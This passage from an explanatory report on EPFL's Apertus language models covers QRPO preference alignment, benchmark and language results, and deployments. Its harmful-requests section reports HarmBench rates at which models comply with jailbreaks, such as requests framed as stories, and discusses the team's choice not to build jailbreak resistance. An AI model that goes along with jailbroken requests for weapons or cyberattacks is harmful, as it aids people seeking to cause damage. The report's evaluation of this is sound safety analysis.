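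Ten reference responses give only a rough estimate of the quantile, in steps of 0.1 and with a standard error of about 0.16 in the middle of the scale. Errors at the lower end do little harm, since a response with a true quantile of 0.4 should become less likely even if the estimate is 0.2. Errors at the top matter more. A response with a true quantile of 0.8 has an 11% chance of beating all ten random reference responses (0.8<sup>10</sup>), and training would then make it more likely when it should become less likely. For a true quantile of 0.9, the chance is 35%. Such errors are probably less common for the 8-billion-parameter model, because most of the outside models were larger and many of their responses should be far above its usual level.

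Matrenok and colleagues tested between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. Results kept improving with more reference responses when the training responses came from the reference model, but one to three were almost enough when they came from a stronger model, since its responses beat most of the reference responses. The Apertus data contain both kinds of training response, so ten reference responses per prompt seems a sensible compromise. For all 453,235 prompts, this meant generating and scoring about 4.5 million responses, but the team had to do this only once for each model and could also use the responses as training examples.

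### How QRPO compares with other methods

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO and two other offline methods, REBEL and SimPO. REBEL fits the difference between the rewards of two responses, so it uses the size of the gap but still needs pairs. SimPO learns from preferences, as DPO does, but it scores a response by its average probability per token and doesn't use a reference model.

The chat experiments used two models, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion, and two datasets, Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback. All four methods used the same reward model, ArmoRM. Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models per method, varied the settings equally and chose the best on separate validation data. They then tested these on AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The scores below are win rates in per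 cent, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. The last row shows the average percentage of test cases passed on programming problems from LeetCode.

| Model and data | Before | DPO | REBEL | SimPO | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 47.7 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 50.6 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 39.4 | 39.5 | 47.0 | 49.8 |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 42.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
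| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| Llama, LeetCode | 20.9 | 30.2 | 26.1 | 22.3 | 32.7 |

QRPO came first with Llama, but with Mistral it was about level with SimPO, and on UltraFeedback it was about level with DPO too. The programming result fits the theory best. The share of tests a program passes is already a score, and recording only which of two programs did better loses some of that information. But QRPO led DPO by 2.5 points, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4, so the result is suggestive but not decisive.

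Matrenok and colleagues also looked at length bias, the tendency of aligned models to favour long answers whether or not they are better. They took the best Llama model for each method on Magpie-Air and checked whether the responses that training had made more likely were also longer. They were for DPO and SimPO, even though SimPO's answers were shorter overall, but QRPO and REBEL showed no such trend. This is probably because ArmoRM's developers trained it to counteract length bias, and part of that correction is lost when its scores are converted into preferences. The benefit therefore depends on the reward model, and Apertus used a different one. QRPO doesn't guarantee short answers either. The Llama model trained on UltraFeedback had a win rate of 65.6% before the correction for length and 49.8% after it, which suggests that long answers had raised its win rate.

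These results also come largely from settings unlike those for Apertus. Most of the best models, across all four methods, were trained with very little restraint on drift, and the best QRPO chat results came with β set to 0.0003. At such values, almost all training responses become less likely, and success depends on the lost probability happening to go to better responses. Matrenok and colleagues saw models improve quickly and then deteriorate sharply. They consider training this way too risky for a general assistant, where damage to untested abilities could go unnoticed, and recommend a larger β and several rounds of training, with fresh responses generated between rounds.

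They also show that, with the same rewards, several rounds with an updated reference model have the same optimum as one round with β divided by the number of rounds, so one round at β = 0.03 has about the same optimum as three rounds at 0.1. The Apertus setting is thus much more conservative than those behind the best chat results, but it lacks the fresh responses that make repeated rounds safer.

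The Apertus team compared QRPO and DPO on the same selected pairs, each with and without length normalisation. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that length normalisation consistently helped both methods. QRPO and DPO did about equally well on the 8-billion-parameter model, but QRPO did better on the 70-billion-parameter one. Based on these results, the team chose length-normalised QRPO.

The only published evidence that QRPO works better than DPO at the larger size is a single sentence. Neither the original report nor EPFL's revised version of July 2026 gives the scores for the comparison, the benchmarks used, or the number of times the team repeated each run. QRPO's tie with DPO at the smaller size and win at the larger one could reflect a real benefit for larger models, but it could also be due to chance or to a β that suited one method better.

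No independent comparison seems to have appeared since, so the evidence for QRPO comes from its three inventors and from a project they all worked on. The experiments on smaller models were careful, but another group might have tuned DPO more thoroughly.

Outsiders can check the comparison between QRPO and DPO using the post-training code, which SwissAI (the initiative's name for its code releases) published under the permissive MIT licence. The code includes both sets of experiments and scripts for repeating the alignment runs. Repeating them takes some care, since the sample SFT command for the 70-billion-parameter model uses a different optimizer, AdamW, and half the reported batch size. That command also reserves 64 nodes of a supercomputer for up to 48 hours. Repeating the comparison on the smaller model would take much less computing power, but the team found no difference between the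 methods at that size.

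## How the aligned models performed and where they fell short

Apart from one sentence on QRPO and DPO, the published results cover only the finished models, so they show the combined effect of pretraining, SFT and preference alignment. EPFL compared the two Apertus models with 18 others available in 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. The table gives average scores in per cent for Apertus, the fully open OLMo 2 32B and two open-weight Llama models. The last row averages the seven above it.

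| Category | Apertus 8B | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural knowledge | 58.6 | 61.5 | 58.1 | 58.2 | 69.6 |
| General knowledge | 56.4 | 61.8 | 67.2 | 58.8 | 71.6 |
| Common sense | 63.6 | 66.7 | 69.5 | 59.7 | 62.0 |
| Instruction following | 70.3 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 89.8 |
| Reasoning | 48.8 | 55.2 | 71.0 | 58.4 | 80.8 |
| Mathematics | 40.4 | 51.6 | 57.4 | 53.2 | 68.6 |
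| Programming | 51.6 | 60.0 | 55.4 | 73.6 | 85.7 |
| Average | 55.7 | 61.7 | 66.0 | 62.4 | 75.4 |

On this average, Apertus 70B is the second-best fully open model, behind OLMo 2, which has less than half as many parameters. Apertus's clearest strength is cultural knowledge. But Llama 3.1 8B, about a ninth of its size, has the same score for instruction following and a slightly higher average.

Apertus's weakness in mathematics is mostly in harder problems. Apertus 70B solved 78% of the school word problems in one benchmark and 31% of the competition problems in another, while Llama 3.3 solved 95% and 60%. EPFL points out that most of the other models, unlike Apertus, had gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and earns a reward for correct attempts.

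The missing training probably explains part of the gap in mathematics and programming. It can't explain all of Apertus's shortfall, because the base model already scored lower on tests of factual knowledge. The 70-billion-parameter base model averaged 58.9 on these tests, against 62.0 for the OLMo 2 32B base model and 66.7 for the Llama 3.1 70B base model. The licence filter seems to have mattered less than the earlier experiment suggested, since the finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 60.9 on MMLU, far above the filtered test model.

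The two Apertus models have unusually close average scores, 6 points apart, compared with 13 points for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. The gap was already small after pretraining, when the two Apertus base models differed by 2 points on factual knowledge. Someone who chooses the smaller model therefore loses relatively little performance, except in mathematics and programming.

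On the six held-out benchmarks, Apertus 70B averaged 51.4, against 58.3 for OLMo 2 32B and 65.8 for Llama 3.3, the same order as before. The smaller Apertus model scored 45.1, below OLMo 2 7B at 47.1, although it beats OLMo 2 7B by 3 points on the average of the seven categories. Eight rounds of revising the SFT mixture may have fitted it slightly to the tests in use, but the held-out benchmarks also lean towards reasoning and mathematics, where Apertus is weak.

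One set of results compares the models before and after post-training. On RULER, a benchmark for finding and combining information in long texts, the larger model's score rose from 71.1 to 81.9 at a length of 32,000 tokens, while the smaller model's fell from 70.3 to 65.9. Llama 3.3 scored 93.7. The larger model's improvement is perhaps surprising, because the SFT examples were no longer than 4,096 tokens.

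### Languages

EPFL tested Apertus in 94 languages, but in some of them the 70B model scored about as well as guessing would. Nearly half of the languages appear only in a trial extension of INCLUDE, a benchmark of regional knowledge. Apertus 70B averaged 41.6 on that extension, with 85 in Danish but 26 in Fante, 25 in Twi and 21 in Oromo. Guessing among the four options would give about 25.

Comparisons between languages are more reliable when the questions are the same, as in Global-MMLU. Apertus 70B scored 74.4 in English, 67.9 in German, 50.6 in Swahili and 38.5 in Yoruba. OLMo 2 32B did better in English and German, but Apertus was ahead by about 5 points in Arabic, 6 in Chinese and 10 in Korean. This is roughly what one would expect, since 40% of Apertus's pretraining data was in languages other than English. Llama 3.3 scored higher than both models in all 15 languages.

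Llama 3.3 also scored higher than Apertus 70B on questions about Switzerland, averaging 74.3 to 67.2 on SwitzerlandQA. The Apertus team built this benchmark, which has 9,167 questions on geography, history, politics, social life and insurance, some of them from naturalisation exams. Llama scored higher even in Romansh, by 68.1 to 62.5, although the automatic translations into Romansh may contain mistakes.

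Apertus did better at translating Romansh. The BLEU scores below, which range from 0 to 100, measure how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| Variety | German to Romansh: Apertus 70B | German to Romansh: Llama 3.3 70B | Romansh to German: Apertus 70B | Romansh to German: Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumantsch Grischun | 28.0 | 21.6 | 44.7 | 35.6 |
| Sursilvan | 15.1 | 11.9 | 36.9 | 28.0 |
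| Vallader | 12.3 | 11.0 | 38.4 | 31.6 |
| Surmiran | 10.8 | 7.9 | 33.7 | 22.1 |
| Puter | 9.9 | 8.7 | 32.7 | 27.5 |
| Sutsilvan | 7.6 | 6.2 | 27.2 | 17.8 |

Apertus 70B scored higher than Llama 3.3 at translating between German and every variety of Romansh, in both directions. Its lead was largest when translating into German, which only requires understanding Romansh. Writing a regional variety is much harder, and the lead was smallest for Puter and Vallader, the two varieties with almost no examples of writing in the SFT data. Apertus 8B scored lower than Llama 3.3 when translating into either of them. The amount of SFT data doesn't fully explain the scores, though. Surmiran had over five times as many dictionary entries as Sursilvan but a lower score, so the amount of each variety in the pretraining data probably matters too.

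### Harmful requests

HarmBench measures how often a model goes along with harmful requests, such as help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack, so lower scores are better. Some requests are direct, while others use jailbreaks, which are prompts that people have written to get round a model's refusals, for example by presenting the request as part of a story.

| Model | All requests | Direct requests | Human-written jailbreaks |
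|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 9B | 6.0 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.6 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 22.5 | 9.7 | 25.1 |
| Apertus 70B | 31.9 | 10.3 | 36.2 |
| Apertus 8B | 35.2 | 16.2 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.8 | 24.7 | 41.6 |

Apertus 70B refused direct harmful requests about as reliably as OLMo 2, but jailbreaks more than tripled its rate of harmful answers. Eight of the eleven other fully open models had a better overall score. The original EPFL report said that Apertus did worse on HarmBench than most other fully open models. The revised version leaves out that sentence, although the scores are the same.

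Results on the other English tests were mixed. On BBQ, which tests for social bias, Apertus 70B scored 67.4 and Apertus 8B 63.9, against 72.0 for Llama 3.3 and 76.6 for OLMo 2 32B. On ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises implicitly toxic statements, the 70B model did worse than the 8B, with 70.3 against 80.2, and all the open-weight models scored at least 84. Both Apertus models produced toxic text only 0.2% of the time when continuing everyday prompts.

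For other languages, the team used LinguaSafe, which covers Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Czech, English, Hungarian, Korean, Malay, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Vietnamese. It weights harmful responses by severity, and lower scores are again better. Averaged over the five kinds of harm, Apertus 70B scored between 46.6 and 48.9 in every language, and English was among the worst. These similar scores are reassuring because safety training done mostly in English often carries over badly to other languages. But they are high compared with the averages of 21 to 45 that LinguaSafe's developers reported for open-weight models, though the developers calculated their averages somewhat differently. EPFL's original report also lists LinguaSafe among the evaluation tools in which the team found problems.

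LinguaSafe covers none of Switzerland's four national languages (German, French, Italian and Romansh), and the other safety benchmarks are in English. At least 137 of the 149 languages in the post-training data therefore had no safety benchmark. The team also tested some high-risk uses by hand, including medical disinformation, weapons, and propaganda in languages with few speakers. It found room for improvement but nothing it thought should delay the release.

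### The decision not to pursue jailbreak resistance

The team deliberately didn't try to make Apertus resistant to jailbreaks. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing, so EPFL argues that safeguards inside an open model are unreliable. It adds that too much emphasis on safety makes a model less useful. It thinks organisations that deploy Apertus should add their own guardrails, such as filters that check prompts and responses.

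The point about further training is right for people with the skill and hardware to retrain the model. Many others will use Apertus through someone else's website, where they can't change the weights but can enter any prompt, including a jailbreak copied from a forum in seconds. The model's refusals are still a barrier to misuse by these users, and the only one if the operator hasn't installed a filter.

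The argument from usefulness is better. A migration office may need an exact translation of a statement about torture, and a model that refuses to discuss violence would be no help. A homework assistant for children needs much stricter limits, so it makes sense to let each operator decide. That is a reason to avoid very strict defaults, but Apertus could have been made considerably more resistant to jailbreaks without them. Jailbreaks worked on Qwen 2.5 72B about 10% of the time, and it still scored 10 points higher than Apertus 70B on instruction following. There is no test of how often each model refuses harmless requests, so nobody can say how much the extra resistance reduces usefulness.

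EPFL also says that, because later training can undo safeguards, the team took precautions earlier by filtering the pretraining data for opt-outs, personal information and toxicity. The toxicity filter removed the worst-scoring 5% of documents in each of nine languages. None of these steps targets dangerous technical knowledge, so a scientific article on how a pathogen spreads would pass all of them.

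The decision also fits poorly with the Swiss AI Charter, whose article on preventing harm includes refusing harmful requests. In the team's survey, 91.3% of respondents said chatbots should always follow this article, the highest share for any of the charter's eleven articles.

### Did alignment change the model's values?

EPFL's revised report does not include a direct test of the Charter's effect. Such a test would give the SFT model and the final model the same controversial prompts, none used in training, and compare how well their responses follow the Charter. A judge other than Qwen3-32B should score the responses, ideally together with some of the Swiss residents whose values the Charter is meant to express. The report's safety benchmarks cannot replace this test, because a model can refuse to help with a cyberattack and still give one-sided answers about immigration.

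A further complication is the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a chatbot before the conversation starts. The one EPFL recommends for Apertus includes a summary of the Charter, so a chatbot using it may give balanced answers because of the prompt rather than its training. A proper test would have to run both models with and without the prompt.

A more basic objection comes from people close to the project. In July 2026, EPFL's Data Science & AI Lab advertised for engineers to work on "safety pretraining", together with the Swiss AI Initiative and the laboratory of Martin Jaggi, one of the three leads of Apertus. In the advertisement, the lab argues that most alignment today is "lipstick-on-a-pig alignment" because it comes after pretraining has already fixed the model's internal representations. The lab wants to teach values from the first token of pretraining, largely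 with synthetic data, so that they develop along with the model's abilities and survive heavy reinforcement learning later. A $1 million award from the funder Coefficient Giving pays for the work, and the methods that work are to go into a new Apertus model with 700 billion parameters.

Some of the evidence on Apertus fits this objection. The team says further training can remove the model's safeguards, and a model that refuses a direct request but complies when the same request is put inside a story seems to have learned something fairly shallow. However, the team had chosen not to work on jailbreaks, and other models resisted them far better. The HarmBench scores may therefore reflect that choice more than the limits of post-training.

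Late alignment also has the advantage of being easier to correct. The team plans to open the Charter to public revision, and if the text changes, the team can score the responses again and repeat the alignment. Values taught during pretraining would be much harder to revise, since the main pretraining run of the 70-billion-parameter model took about 6 million GPU hours.

The case for safety pretraining depends largely on whether values learned in pretraining are harder to remove. One could test this by training two models of the same size, one with safety pretraining and one aligned only afterwards, on the same harmful examples and counting how many it takes before each stops refusing. The lab calls its early results encouraging but gives no figures in the advertisement. It also concedes that safety pretraining would be "worthless" if it broke down under later reinforcement learning. The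 lab expects ordinary alignment to break down in this way, and it has yet to show that its own method holds up.

### Apertus 1.5 and evidence from use

Apertus 1.5 accepts image and audio input and is better than the first version at reasoning, instruction following and tool use, according to EPFL's launch announcement. Xu and colleagues describe changes to the post-training data, which include the back-translated Romansh texts and preference prompts in more languages. Jaggi presented the release as an improvement based on feedback rather than an entirely new model. The announcement gave no benchmark scores, but companies that have tried both versions have described the difference.

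Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested Apertus in ZüriCityGPT, its search tool for residents' questions about the city. Its head of generative AI projects, Josef Kruckenberg, told Ibrahim that version 1.5 gives more useful answers, follows instructions better and more often declines to answer when it lacks the information. It still trails commercial models in the quality Liip considers most important, faithfulness, which means that the sources support every part of an answer. The agency had not used Apertus in any client project. Liip also found that some errors came from the surrounding software. The tool once gave a wrong figure for Zurich's population, partly because its search component had not picked the latest source.

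Artificialy, an AI company in Ticino, is more positive. It often prefers Apertus for translation, especially between Switzerland's national languages or when documents are sensitive. The canton of Ticino has decided to move its automatic translation of administrative documents to Apertus. The canton's migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages and can't easily send them to a foreign provider. Artificialy builds products on Apertus and so has an interest in its reputation, but it finds version 1.5 still behind other open-weight models at tasks in which a model carries out several steps by itself. One of the company's specialists estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

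Apertus is in demand for translation and for work where privacy or openness matters more than raw ability, which matches its benchmark results fairly well. AI Singapore chose it as a basis for one of its models for Southeast Asian languages because researchers can see exactly what data it was trained on. The Basel news outlet Bajour runs it on its own machines to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts, and its editor Samuel Hufschmid also gives transparency as the reason.

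By September 2026, Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than 100 models derived from Apertus. These counts are better evidence of use than the four million downloads, but they don't show how many people rely on the systems or how well the systems work. EPFL advised from the start that Apertus be used only after "extensive use-case alignment and additional testing", and it lists structured studies with professionals and the public among the work still to be done.
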